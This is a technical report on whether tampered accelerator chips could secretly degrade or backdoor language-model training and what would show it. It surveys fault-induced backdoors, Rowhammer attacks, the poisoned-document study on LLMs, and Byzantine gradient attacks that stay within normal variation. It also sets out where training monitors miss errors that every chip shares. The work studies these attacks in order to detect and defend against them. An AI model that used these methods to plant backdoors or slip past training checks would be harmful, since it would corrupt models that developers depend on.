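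Repeating a large run would double its cost. Developers instead train a series of small models, fit a curve called a scaling law to their losses, and extend it to the size of the real run. They can also compare the new model's test scores with those of an earlier model at the same stage of training.

These comparisons differ greatly in precision, and the most precise ones are available only for small models.

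### How much clean runs differ

Before simulating any faults, Altenbernd and colleagues trained their 60-million-parameter model from ten different seeds and got an evaluation loss of 4.30 ± 0.006. They also fixed every source of randomness, so two fault-free runs with the same seed ended with identical weights. This let them detect any corruption in the weights, but they judged harm by whether the loss moved outside the variation between seeds, so a fault that raised the loss by 0.003 would have counted as harmless.

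Xia and colleagues measured a narrower spread by repeating the same clean run. Even identical runs can differ slightly on GPUs, for example because the order of some additions varies. Final losses differed by at most 0.00046 for a model with 135 million parameters and 0.00039 for one with 124 million. At individual steps, however, the losses differed by up to 0.0093 and 0.0032, respectively, so a single mid-run reading is much less informative than the final loss. The runs were also short, so they had little time to drift apart.

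Larger studies of seeds have still used small models. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues retrained five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. Most runs behaved very similarly, but a few were outliers, so an outlier on tampered chips would not be suspicious by itself.

Test scores are often noisier than the loss. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues compared 30 benchmarks on 375 models. They defined a benchmark's noise as the variation in a model's score from one late checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to the next, and its signal as how well it separates better models from worse ones. Benchmarks differed widely in their ratio of signal to noise. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that HELMET, a test of how well models handle long texts, gave variable results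 when only the training seed changed, so the team training SmolLM3 used a different test.

A benchmark can also miss a difference that the loss shows clearly, as MMLU-Pro did with NVIDIA's four-bit and eight-bit models.

### How accurate is a forecast?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss based on models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI called the forecast highly accurate but didn't say how large the error was. For a model with a loss near 2, even a 1% error would be about 0.02, more than three times the spread Altenbernd and colleagues found between seeds.

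The best-known scaling law shows how much a forecast can depend on the fit. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled the loss of a network with N parameters trained on D tokens as

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

E is the irreducible loss, which training cannot remove because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered many of the original data points from a figure and refitted the formula. They got noticeably different constants and concluded that the original fit was poor.

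For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of Hoffmann and colleagues' largest model, the two papers' constants give losses of 1.94 and 1.97, a gap of about 0.04 before rounding. A company that fits a curve to its own carefully matched runs should forecast more accurately than this, because one of the two fits was faulty. But the faulty fit was in one of the field's most influential papers and went uncorrected for two years.

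### What a small gap in loss costs

Suppose the reducible loss R falls in proportion to C⁻ᵅ, where C is the compute. If a trojan wastes a fraction f of the compute, the run gets only (1 − f)C, and the reducible loss becomes R(1 − f)⁻ᵅ. For small f, this adds about αfR to the loss.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives an early scaling law with an α of 0.05 and no irreducible loss, so R is the whole loss. If the loss is 2 and a tenth of the compute is wasted, the added loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.01.

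The 2024 refit gives an α of about 0.18 when the developer divides compute sensibly between parameters and data. Waste can still be hard to see despite the larger exponent, because most of the loss in this fit is irreducible. At the size used above, R is only 0.157, so wasting a tenth of the compute adds about 0.003 to the loss.

The table reverses the calculation and gives the share of a large run's compute that each gap described above could hide.

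| Gap in final loss | Where a gap of this size arose | Compute wasted, 2020 law | Compute wasted, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | repeats of the same small run | 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.006 | ten seeds of a small model | 6% | 19% |
| 0.04 | two fits of one scaling law | 33% | 72% |

The spreads in the first two rows come from small models and may differ for large ones. The last row is an upper range, for a developer whose forecast is as unreliable as the two published fits suggest. Still, the two fitted laws differ by a factor of two to four, and more waste could stay hidden under the more recent one.

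Wasted compute is a convenient unit for the harm, but it doesn't capture every case. A biased gradient may leave an error floor that no amount of extra training can remove. The harm could also fall mainly on one skill and barely affect the average loss.

### Why the gap disappears without a twin

Suppose a buyer compares training runs on a suspect chip with runs on a chip known to be sound, to find out whether the suspect chip raises the loss by 0.01. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.006, the difference between one run on each chip has a standard deviation of 0.0085, so a gap of 0.01 could easily be chance. About six runs on each chip would detect the effect four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the effect is 0.003, the buyer needs more than 60 runs on each. That many runs are possible with a model that trains in an hour, but not with one that occupies a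 data centre for months.

Using the same seed on both chips is of limited help, because the trusted chip may have a different design, and genuine designs round differently. Once two runs differ in any bit, their weights drift apart, as they did on the faulty nodes that Ma and colleagues studied. Over a long run, the same-seed run on the trusted chip probably becomes little more informative than a run with another seed. The spread of 0.0005 that Xia and colleagues measured applies to short repeated runs on the same hardware.

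A forecast is also weaker if every chip contains the trojan. The developer trains the small models on the same chips as the large one, so an always-on alteration raises their loss too, and the scaling law is fitted to tampered runs. If the alteration wastes 10% of every run's compute, the small runs all lie on a slightly higher loss curve and the large run lands where that curve predicts, so the forecast looks accurate.

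Only harm that changes with scale would produce a deviation from the forecast. A rounding bias might do this by building up over a long run, or by becoming important when the learning rate falls at the end. A triggered alteration that stayed off during short runs would also make the large run worse than expected, without affecting the forecast. The developer would see the shortfall, but large runs disappoint for many reasons, including a poor batch of data or a learning rate that doesn't suit the larger model.

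### A restart after a trillion tokens

SmolLM3 had a serious defect that the loss did not reveal. Hugging Face planned to train the 3-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens, but stopped after 1 trillion and started again. According to Hugging Face, the loss curve looked fine, but the model's test scores were lower than expected.

The team had saved checkpoints from SmolLM2, an earlier, smaller model, and could compare SmolLM3 with it at intermediate stages of training. SmolLM3 was performing about as well as SmolLM2 and levelling off at similar points. Hugging Face concluded that SmolLM3 would probably end up no better than SmolLM2, despite costing almost twice as much to train.

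The cause was a software bug. Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across several GPUs, and each GPU fills its part with random starting values. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that all the GPUs in a group used the same random seed instead of different ones, so their parts of the matrix started with the same numbers. Hugging Face says that half of the weights were not properly initialized.

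If the bug really made the model use almost twice the compute its quality justified, it wasted nearly half the compute. By the two scaling laws above, that would raise the final loss by about 0.07 or 0.02, depending on the law. Neither law was fitted to SmolLM3, so these figures are rough, but they show how a loss curve can look normal while a run wastes nearly half its compute.

The SmolLM2 comparison worked because the shortfall was large and the earlier run did not have the bug. A trojan that caused a 5% shortfall would have been much harder to catch this way. If the same tampered chips had trained both models, the comparison would not have shown the harm. An earlier model trained on a different generation of chips would be a better reference, but by then the developer has usually changed the data and architecture too.

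The team was also able to repair the defect because it was in code they could read and change. If the chips had been at fault, the team would presumably have searched the same software and found nothing.

### Small changes that agree with each other

Research on distributed training has shown that an attacker can do a lot of damage while staying within normal variation. In this research, a server collects gradients from many workers, some of which the attacker controls. Gradients vary even among the other workers, because each sees different data. The usual defence is to discard gradients that lie too far from the rest.

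In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg got around this defence with small, coordinated changes. The corrupted workers use their own data to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each gradient element. They then all send the same false value, which is closer to the mean than many honest values are.

One gradient element might have honest values with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. If 40 honest workers send such values and 10 corrupted workers all send −0.9, the average is −0.1, so the weight moves the wrong way. The false values are only one standard deviation below the honest mean, and about six of the honest values are lower still. If the server discards the ten highest and ten lowest values, the average falls further, to about −0.2, because this removes ten high honest values and about six low ones but keeps six of the false ones.

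Baruch and colleagues report an experiment in which corrupting 20% of the workers was enough to reduce the accuracy of a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, by 50%, even though each change looked ordinary on its own. The experiment used a small image model, however.

A later defence relies on the attack being consistent over time. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) proved that rules which look only at the current step can fail when attackers keep pushing in the same direction. In its remedy, each worker sends a running average of its gradients, and the server limits how far any worker can pull the result away from the previous one. Averaging reduces random noise but leaves a constant shift unchanged. If the running average keeps 90% of its old value at each step, independent noise shrinks to about 23% of its original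 size. A false value that was one standard deviation from the mean is then more than four of the new, smaller standard deviations away.

This detection method uses the same arithmetic that makes biased rounding dangerous. But it requires uncompromised workers for comparison, and there are none if the trojan is in the design of the chip they all use.

The defence that Xia and colleagues propose against accidental faults has the same limit. It measures how much each layer enlarges the numbers passing through it on each GPU, and compares every GPU with the median of the rest. This can reveal a fault on one GPU, but an error shared by all of them would shift the median too and could go undetected.

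In other ways, a chip-level attacker is worse off than the one in *A Little Is Enough*. A corrupted worker can identify which numbers are gradients and choose a harmful direction for each weight, while a matrix unit normally can't do either. The CIFAR-10 result therefore shows that small, consistent changes can do damage, but not that a rounding circuit could produce the changes needed.

### Software that falsified engineering calculations

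At least one group has built a tool to quietly falsify numerical results, although the tool was software and the calculations were unrelated to machine learning. *fast16* (2026), from the security company SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, is the first public analysis of the tool, a Windows program whose main parts date from July and August 2005.

The program installs a driver that intercepts other programs as the computer reads them from disk and changes their code in memory. It checks only executable files marked by Intel's compiler, comparing their code with 101 patterns. Most of its changes redirect the target program. One inserted block of floating-point instructions rescales values in the target program's internal arrays. SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more patterns. These were tools for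 precise calculation in fields such as civil engineering and physics.

Symantec's *Fast16*, a follow-up by another security company, confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate crashes and explosions. In LS-DYNA, one of the routines works like this:

1. It checks whether the simulation uses one of three mathematical models for high explosives.
2. It waits until a quantity in the simulation has reached five times its initial value.
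3. It does nothing more until the density of the simulated material reaches 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which Symantec says uranium reaches only under the shock of an implosion.
4. From there, it reduces the calculated stress in proportion to the extra density, on a straight line that would reach 1% of the true value at a density of 60.

By this rule, the result is about 3% too low at a density of 31 and 10% too low at 33. The error grows smoothly from zero, so the output has no jump.

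Reversemode's independent analysis, *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), had already found this shape. It describes one region where values pass through unchanged, one where they fall in a straight line, and one where they stay at a fixed level. The program sets the boundaries once and keeps them whatever the simulation does next. Reversemode could not identify the physical quantity but listed constants of 19, 48 and 60. The last two match end densities in Symantec's report, and uranium's normal density is about 19 grams per cubic centimetre.

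The program most clearly resembles tampered chips in how it got around checking. SentinelLABS points out that repeating a calculation on a separate, clean system would have exposed the sabotage. But the program copied itself to other computers on the local network, so a second machine there was likely to give the same wrong answer, in effect a common-mode error in software.

It is unclear how well the deception worked. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* quotes the physicist David Albright, who thinks values 1 to 5% too low would probably not have looked unusual to the engineers. Under the LS-DYNA rule, the error stays within 5% up to a density of about 31.5. Symantec is less sure, because the program changed only single output values, and an expert might have noticed that they were no longer consistent with related values.

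Symantec also found indirect evidence that the users noticed a problem. The program contains separate code for up to ten builds of the simulation software, and support for one older version seems to have been added after support for a newer one. Perhaps the engineers saw strange results, blamed the new version and went back to the old one, and the attackers then added support for it. If so, the sabotage continued after the engineers noticed its effects because they mistook the cause.

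Who built fast16 and whom they targeted is less certain than what it does. Its name appears in a US National Security Agency file that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. The file lists drivers that the agency's operators might find on a computer, with an instruction beside fast16 to carry on. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the United States or an ally wrote the program.

Zetter Zero Day reports that nuclear experts are certain the target was Iran's weapons programme. Albright himself is more cautious, saying that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran, but that he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, which republished an analysis by Symantec's collaborators, calls Iran a "credible target".

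The program had advantages that a trojan in a matrix unit would lack. It could read which physical model the user had selected and what density the material had reached, and its developers could apparently update it when the targets changed software versions. The errors it introduced were also far larger than a rounding error.

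## Could altered arithmetic plant a chosen behaviour?

Altered arithmetic probably could not plant a chosen behaviour by itself. Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in small image-recognition models by simulating hardware faults during training. But the attackers in those experiments could choose which images to disturb, and they caused errors far larger than rounding errors. No published experiment has done this to a language model or with a trojan in the arithmetic circuits, so any conclusion about such trojans is an inference from other kinds of attack.

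Planting a chosen behaviour is a stricter goal than making a model generally worse. A model with a backdoor responds as the attacker wants to a particular input, such as a phrase or a pattern in a picture, and performs normally on everything else. Papers on backdoors call this input a trigger, but "cue" is clearer here because a hardware trojan has a separate trigger.

A steady error can make a model worse by pushing its weights in almost any harmful direction. To plant a backdoor, it has to push them towards a particular link between a cue and a response, and information about that link has to reach the weights.

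### Faults that teach a false association

In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) simulated an attacker who disturbs the training calculations but leaves the data alone. Their networks recognized handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. The hidden layers used the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

The attacker picks a target digit, such as 8. For half of the training images of an 8, the fault forces some ReLUs in one layer to return zero. These images are still labelled 8, so the later layers learn to associate those zeros with an 8. After training, the attacker obtains the weights of the affected neurons and solves a set of inequalities to find an image that makes these neurons return zero without any fault. The network then tends to classify that image as an 8, even if it looks like a noisy icon.

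In these experiments, 60% to 100% of such images fooled the network. The main network's accuracy on ordinary digits stayed between 96.9% and 98%, compared with about 97.3% without faults.

The success rates should be compared with a baseline, because images made this way are unlike those that networks are trained on. When Breier and colleagues tried the same method on untampered networks, a third to two thirds of the images usually landed in a single class, and in one case all of them did. They argue that the untampered networks were much less confident. However, some of the average confidences they report are below 10%, which is impossible for the top choice among ten digits, so it is unclear what was averaged. The faults probably gave the attacker control over the class, but the raw success rate overstates their contribution.

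Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues applied the idea to larger networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes in *DeepBaR* (2024). They fine-tuned already trained models for one or ten passes through the data, simulating faults in a whole layer of ReLUs on 90% of the target class's images. They then made small changes to other photographs until that layer returned values close to zero. The table shows how many of the changed photographs the networks put in the target class.

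| Network | Passes | Fault in an early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1 | 6.9% | 46.0% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 7.2% | 46.4% | 70.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 13.9% | 77.9% | 97.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1 | not tested | not tested | 3.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | not tested | not tested | 88.9% |

The attack worked well only in late layers, possibly because few layers remain between them and the output. The 88.9% result for DenseNet-121 is also weaker than it looks, because the network's confidence in the attacker's class never exceeded 10%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by at most 1.7 percentage points.

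The attacker needs the trained weights and the model's code to make these pictures. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues compare their method with an attack that changes only the input picture and leaves training untouched. That attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on all three networks, so the faults were not essential. They did make the pictures subtler and easier to produce, because the other attack needed the full training data and left more visible noise.

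### A backdoor from flipped bits

Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022) came closer to a conventional backdoor in *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory*, with one pattern that works on many pictures. They modelled an attacker who runs a program on the same cloud machine as the victim. The program uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by accessing neighbouring cells very rapidly.

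The flips corrupt feature maps, the intermediate results that an image network computes for each picture. In every batch of 64 pictures, the attack disturbs one picture from the target class. Once the model is in use, the attacker queries it to find a square pattern, covering about 1% of the picture, that produces the target answer.

Cai and colleagues tested five networks on two sets of small images. The pattern worked at least 99.9% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.6 percentage points on average. Patterns found the same way on an untampered model worked less than 25% of the time, so most of the effect came from the faults. In one network, the attack still worked when only a tenth of the batches contained a fault.

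The main weakness is the assumption that an attacker with no prior knowledge of the training data can hit the feature maps of one class throughout training. Cai and colleagues do not show how the attacker would recognize that class.

The size of the errors matters too. The researchers flipped exponent bits because they expected changes to the sign or fraction bits to be too small for the network to learn from. Flipping a bit too high in the exponent would ruin the training. A rounding error is smaller than the error from any flip they considered useful.

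An always-on rounding bias therefore has little in common with these attacks, which single out one class of picture and change its values drastically.

### Keeping the behaviour in the chip

The attack is easier if the malicious function stays in the hardware and acts only when someone uses the finished model. Clements and Lao studied a chip built to run one trained network, whose weights the attacker knows. The attacker can calculate which neurons to alter, and by how much, to make the network give a chosen answer for a chosen image.

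In a network for handwritten digits, this required altering an average of 0.39% of the neurons in the fifth layer, about 23 of them, and worked in 99% of attempts. On ordinary test images, the tampered network gave the same predictions as the original.

General-purpose accelerators are harder to attack in this way because they are usually manufactured before the model exists. Warnecke and colleagues solved this by designing a trojan that is inactive when the chip leaves the factory. The attacker later gains access to a device containing the chip, extracts the finished model, calculates a few replacement weights and loads them into the trojan. The trojan then swaps in those weights whenever the device runs that model.

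They demonstrated this with a traffic-sign network on a commercial accelerator design. The network classified stop signs as right-of-way signs when the picture contained a certain pattern. The trojan replaced 30 weights and made the circuit 0.24% larger, without slowing it down. Inspecting the stored model would not reveal the attack, because the weights change only inside the chip.

In both attacks, the model's weights are fixed, so the attacker can work out the necessary alteration on a copy, test it, and have the circuit repeat it every time. During training, the weights change at every step, so a replacement calculated for one step may be wrong by the next. The attacker also cannot write the desired weights directly. The errors have to lead the optimizer to those weights while the rest of the data keeps moving the weights toward other values.

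But the backdoor stays in the chip, so the model behaves normally if the owner moves it to a clean chip. An attacker who wanted the backdoor in every copy of the model would have to try the harder method.

Ordinary differences in rounding can also activate a backdoor that someone has put into the weights by other means, as in the models Möller and colleagues built, whose behaviour depends on the GPU. Their result does not show that arithmetic can plant the backdoor itself.

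### How little data a backdoor needs

The best evidence that a backdoor needs little training signal comes from poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment with 250 malicious documents, which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic collaborated on the project.

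Researchers trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a cue phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write normally until it encountered the cue, then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or one in every 620,000 tokens of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

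Success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, in experiments with two other behaviours. In one, a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a cue. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to comply with harmful requests when the cue was present.

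Anthropic cautions that the pattern in these results may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code. Earlier work found such behaviours harder to plant than gibberish output.

### Why a circuit cannot simply supply the same signal

The poisoned documents work because the chip calculates correctly. Each document puts the cue next to the response. The backward pass computes how to change every weight to make that response more likely after that cue, so the attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights or even its design.

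A tampered circuit would have to produce similar changes through calculation errors on unrelated text, and a rough estimate shows how hard this is. The gradient from a poisoned document can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each of the 13 billion weights. If an error produces an arrow of the same length in a random direction, the part that lies along the same line as the first arrow is typically 1/√(13 billion) of its length, or less than a thousandth of a percent, and is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way.

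Real gradients are not spread evenly over all those dimensions, so the estimate overstates the difficulty. Rounding errors aren't always random either, as the GPT-2 failure showed, but an attacker could not have chosen which way those errors pushed the weights.

The figure of 420,000 tokens therefore measures how little data an attacker needs when the rest of the training system works correctly. No experiment has measured how much altered arithmetic would be needed to get the same result.

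### Difficulties and barriers

An attacker trying to plant a backdoor in a language model by tampering with an arithmetic circuit faces four obstacles. Some would only make the attack harder, but others rule out certain kinds of trojan unless the attacker has help from outside the chip.

**The circuit receives only numbers.** A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. These usually start out random and change during training, so a chip designer cannot know which numbers will represent a particular phrase. The image attacks avoided this problem by assuming that the attacker could tell when a picture of the target class was being processed.

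This is a barrier for an always-on alteration, because its rule contains no information about the cue or the response. Its errors might give the model an odd habit, but the attacker could not choose the habit in advance. A triggered alteration would need an outside signal to identify the right text. An attacker who controlled part of the training data might be able to provide that signal, but could then use poisoned documents without altering the chip.

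**The chip is made before the model, the data and the software.** This also makes it hard to plant a precisely chosen behaviour with a trojan whose function is fixed at manufacture. Even if the designer guessed the general type of model, they would not know how the software will divide its matrices into tiles or which chip will process each tile. Both change when developers change the batch size, the number format or the number of chips.

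Warnecke and colleagues show that a trojan can receive its instructions later, so the barrier can be overcome, though with difficulty. But they loaded replacement weights for a model that had already been trained. During training, the attacker would probably have to keep updating the instructions as the weights changed, which would require continuing access to the training system. Anyone with that access might find it simpler to alter the data or the saved weights.

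**Each example is averaged with many others.** This makes an attack harder, but published attacks have overcome it. Cai and colleagues disturbed one picture in a batch of 64. In a language model's batch of a million tokens, a poisoned document of average length from the 2025 study would make up 0.17% of the batch. The study's 13-billion-parameter model would train for 260,000 steps with batches that size, and at most 250 of those steps would include a poisoned document.

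The signal can survive this dilution, probably because the cue is rare in clean text, so the other examples do little to weaken the new association. Concentrating the signal doesn't necessarily help. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest that a backdoor has to be reinforced over a certain number of successive updates, but they have not confirmed this. If they are right, a single well-timed fault would work less well than many small ones, and a circuit would have to produce the right error repeatedly as the model changed.

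**Later training may erase the effect**, though how much varies. Breier and colleagues say that retraining without faults would stop their fooling images from working. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues retrained a VGG-19 model on a mixture of ordinary photographs and 1,000 of the attack's images, correctly labelled, and the attack's success rate fell to about 5%. A developer could do this only after suspecting the attack and reproducing it.

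The language-switching backdoor lasted longer. Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and its success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how they had arranged the poisoned examples, but they tested only three arrangements and drew no general rule. Anthropic says a real attacker would also have to design a backdoor that survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant.

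If the tampered chips also performed the post-training, their errors could in principle renew the effect. But the circuit would again have to identify the right calculations, in a model whose weights and training data had changed since the first stage.

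## Can a loss spike be traced to tampered hardware?

Training logs cannot prove that tampered hardware caused a loss spike. They sometimes point to a faulty chip, but the signs a trojan would probably leave also have innocent causes. Nobody has published logs from a training run on a chip with a trojan, so everything below about tampering is inferred from healthy runs, chips that broke by accident and simulated faults.

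### Ordinary runs spike often

The loss in large training runs can spike so often that a single spike is weak evidence about the hardware. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models on its open language models (unrelated to Kimi K2), describes a run that trained a 375-billion-parameter model for 450,000 steps. The team counted a spike whenever the gap between the loss and the median of recent steps exceeded five times the usual fluctuation. The run had 376 spikes, most of them in stretches of training that the team later discarded by returning to an earlier checkpoint. In one spike, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps.

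The timing of a spike is also weak evidence of tampering. According to *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model from the same institute, the vast majority of that model's spikes came in the first 40% of training. In most of the newer runs, only 43% to 67% came that early. The likely reason, according to *K2-Horizon*, is that the newer runs held the learning rate at its peak, while the older one lowered it gradually. A burst of late spikes may therefore result from the learning rate schedule rather than from aging or sabotaged chips.

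### The same batches, replayed

When the loss spikes, the data is the natural first thing to suspect. The loss of Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, spiked roughly 20 times, according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training. Google recovered by returning to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipping the data that had triggered it.

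But the data caused spikes only in combination with a particular state of the model. When the PaLM team replayed the same batches from different checkpoints, the spikes did not come back, according to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026). Results from two of the models in *K2-Horizon* support this. The models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, saw the same batches at every step, yet the smaller one had 509 spikes and the larger one 105.

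In the 375-billion-parameter run, replays sometimes reproduced a spike. In one case, the loss rose from roughly 0.9 to 18 around step 199,555, so the team restarted from step 199,500. Six of the next ten attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within a few steps of it. The pattern ended only when the team went back to step 196,000. More spikes followed near step 200,520. The run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times, and got past that point only after going back to an earlier one.

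The two cases are probably compatible. A checkpoint from just before a spike contains nearly the same weights and optimizer averages that produced the spike. A run restarted a few thousand steps earlier has time to diverge slightly from the original, because large GPU runs are rarely exactly reproducible.

An alteration triggered by certain numbers could behave the same way. A short replay would send almost the same numbers through the circuit and set off the alteration again, while a longer one might change the numbers enough to avoid the trigger. So tampering remains possible whether the spike recurs on the same chips or disappears.

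### How ordinary spikes start

Loss spikes can also occur on healthy chips, for several reasons. The simplest is that the optimizer takes too large a step. With a quadratic loss, each step multiplies a weight's distance from its best value by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. If ηλ is above 2, the weight lands on the other side of its best value, farther away than before.

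A real loss surface is steeper in some places than others, so the weights can bounce out of a steep region and settle in a flatter one. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows this with two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. At a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps and then settles where the curvature is low enough. The paper treats it as an open question whether spikes in large runs work this way.

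Adam can cause an overshoot because its average of squared gradients lags behind sudden changes. Suppose a weight's gradient has been constant and then becomes ten times larger. If β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.999, the update grows to about five times its normal size over the next 15 to 20 steps. If β₂ is 0.95 instead, the update grows by only about a tenth. *COPUS* describes a related case in which the learning rate rose with the batch size while Adam's average still reflected the earlier gradients, so the steps were too large until the average caught up. The logged update size should rise along with the spike or just before it.

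An unusual batch can also produce a large gradient. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes a model trained on a mixture of text, biological sequences and molecular structures. Its loss spiked several times and recovered without intervention, and checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike did about equally well on held-out data. According to the paper, the most likely cause was an occasional batch with a high gradient.

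Attention scores (also called attention logits) can grow until each token attends almost entirely to one other token. This growth may be a symptom of a problem as well as a cause. In the FlashAttention-3 failure, Chen and colleagues found that wrong gradients increased the scores, and the larger scores came with larger keys, which made the gradients worse.

A similar problem can occur at the model's output, where the last layer gives every possible next token a score, or output logit. As with attention scores, adding the same number to all the logits doesn't change the tokens' probabilities in exact arithmetic. But Adam tends to make the logits' average drift, and the gaps between neighboring BF16 numbers grow with their size. Logits of 256.4 and 257.4 round to 256 and 258, which doubles the difference between them. This makes the second token 7.4 times as likely as the first, instead of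 2.7 times.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters for a long time at a very high learning rate. The models that kept the whole output layer in BF16 failed first. Those that used BF16 for multiplication but kept FP32 master weights failed later, and those that used FP32 throughout the layer stayed stable with all five random seeds. The failing runs looked healthy for a long time before the loss began to rise irreversibly. A chip with coarser or biased rounding might make such a failure happen sooner, and the loss curve would look the same. The researchers caution that their results may not carry over to larger models at normal learning rates.

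They also studied shorter spikes, from which the model recovers. Skipping the batches that triggered them and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only delayed the next spike, so the model was already vulnerable when it reached those batches.

Overflow is easier to recognize. In FP16, a result that is too large becomes infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN. BF16's wider range makes overflow rare.

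Software bugs can produce the same symptoms as nearly any of these problems. The faulty subtraction in FlashAttention-3 was already known. Engineers had found it in 2024 through a NaN that appeared with extreme scores, and FlashAttention-2 got an optional fix that is off by default. FlashAttention-3 never got the fix, according to Chen and colleagues, and in their run the flaw caused a huge gradient without any NaN.

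Hardware also fails by accident, though it is unclear how many spikes this causes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's figure of one hardware failure about every 2.78 hours when training on 16,000 GPUs. Most such failures are not silent, and *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in Llama 3's training to silent data corruption. Both figures count interruptions, so they leave out faults that caused a spike without stopping the run.

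### Signals that might separate the causes

The loss curve is the least specific signal. When Altenbernd and colleagues introduced faults into the forward pass, they occasionally saw small loss spikes that vanished immediately, and concluded that these cannot be told apart from normal training behaviour.

Some faults sharply increase the gradient norm measured before clipping. In one set of experiments, the norm stayed near 2 in most runs, but certain faults in the backward pass pushed it to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Healthy runs can also reach the lower end of that range. *CAST* (2026), a comparison of methods for controlling gradients, counted how often the norm exceeded twice its recent median during 4,500 steps. The count ranged from 1 with one method to 422 with another, and with a third method the norm reached 919 in a single peak. A developer would need to know what is normal for the chosen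 method before treating a jump as a hardware fault.

The norm also gives little warning of a spike. In *K2-Horizon*, spikes were more likely only in the ten steps after a raised norm, and the rise may already have been part of the spike.

Attention scores are more informative if the developer records them at every step. A fault in the routine that computes the scores made the largest one jump to between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰. Altenbernd and colleagues call such a sudden jump a strong indicator of corruption, because the scores normally change smoothly and even an unusually large update could not move them so far. The speed of the change matters more than the size, since typical scores in the repaired FlashAttention-3 run gradually reached tens of thousands without any hardware fault. A trojan that adds a small rounding bias would presumably also act gradually.

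The spectral norms of the weights are also a weak clue, because they can rise on hardware that works correctly, as they did before the loss exploded in the GPT-2 run with flash attention. An engineer might use them to find which layer to examine, but probably not to learn why its weights grew.

The best way to find one bad chip is to compare it with the others. Chips that train on different examples in the same step use the same weights, so their internal values should be similar in size. If one chip's values repeatedly differ in size from the others', the shared weights and the learning rate are unlikely to be the cause. But this comparison can't reveal an error that affects every chip in the same way.

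### What automatic detectors catch

Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector around the size of the optimizer's updates. At each step it finds the group of weights with the largest typical update, and measures how much that size has changed since the previous step. It raises an alarm when

change in update size > μ/(α√ΔG),

where μ is the average change during warm-up, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm, and α sets the sensitivity. With α at 0.05 and a rise of 1 in the gradient norm, the update size has to change by 20 times the average amount. If the norm rises by 100, a change of twice the average is enough. After an alarm, the software repeats the step.

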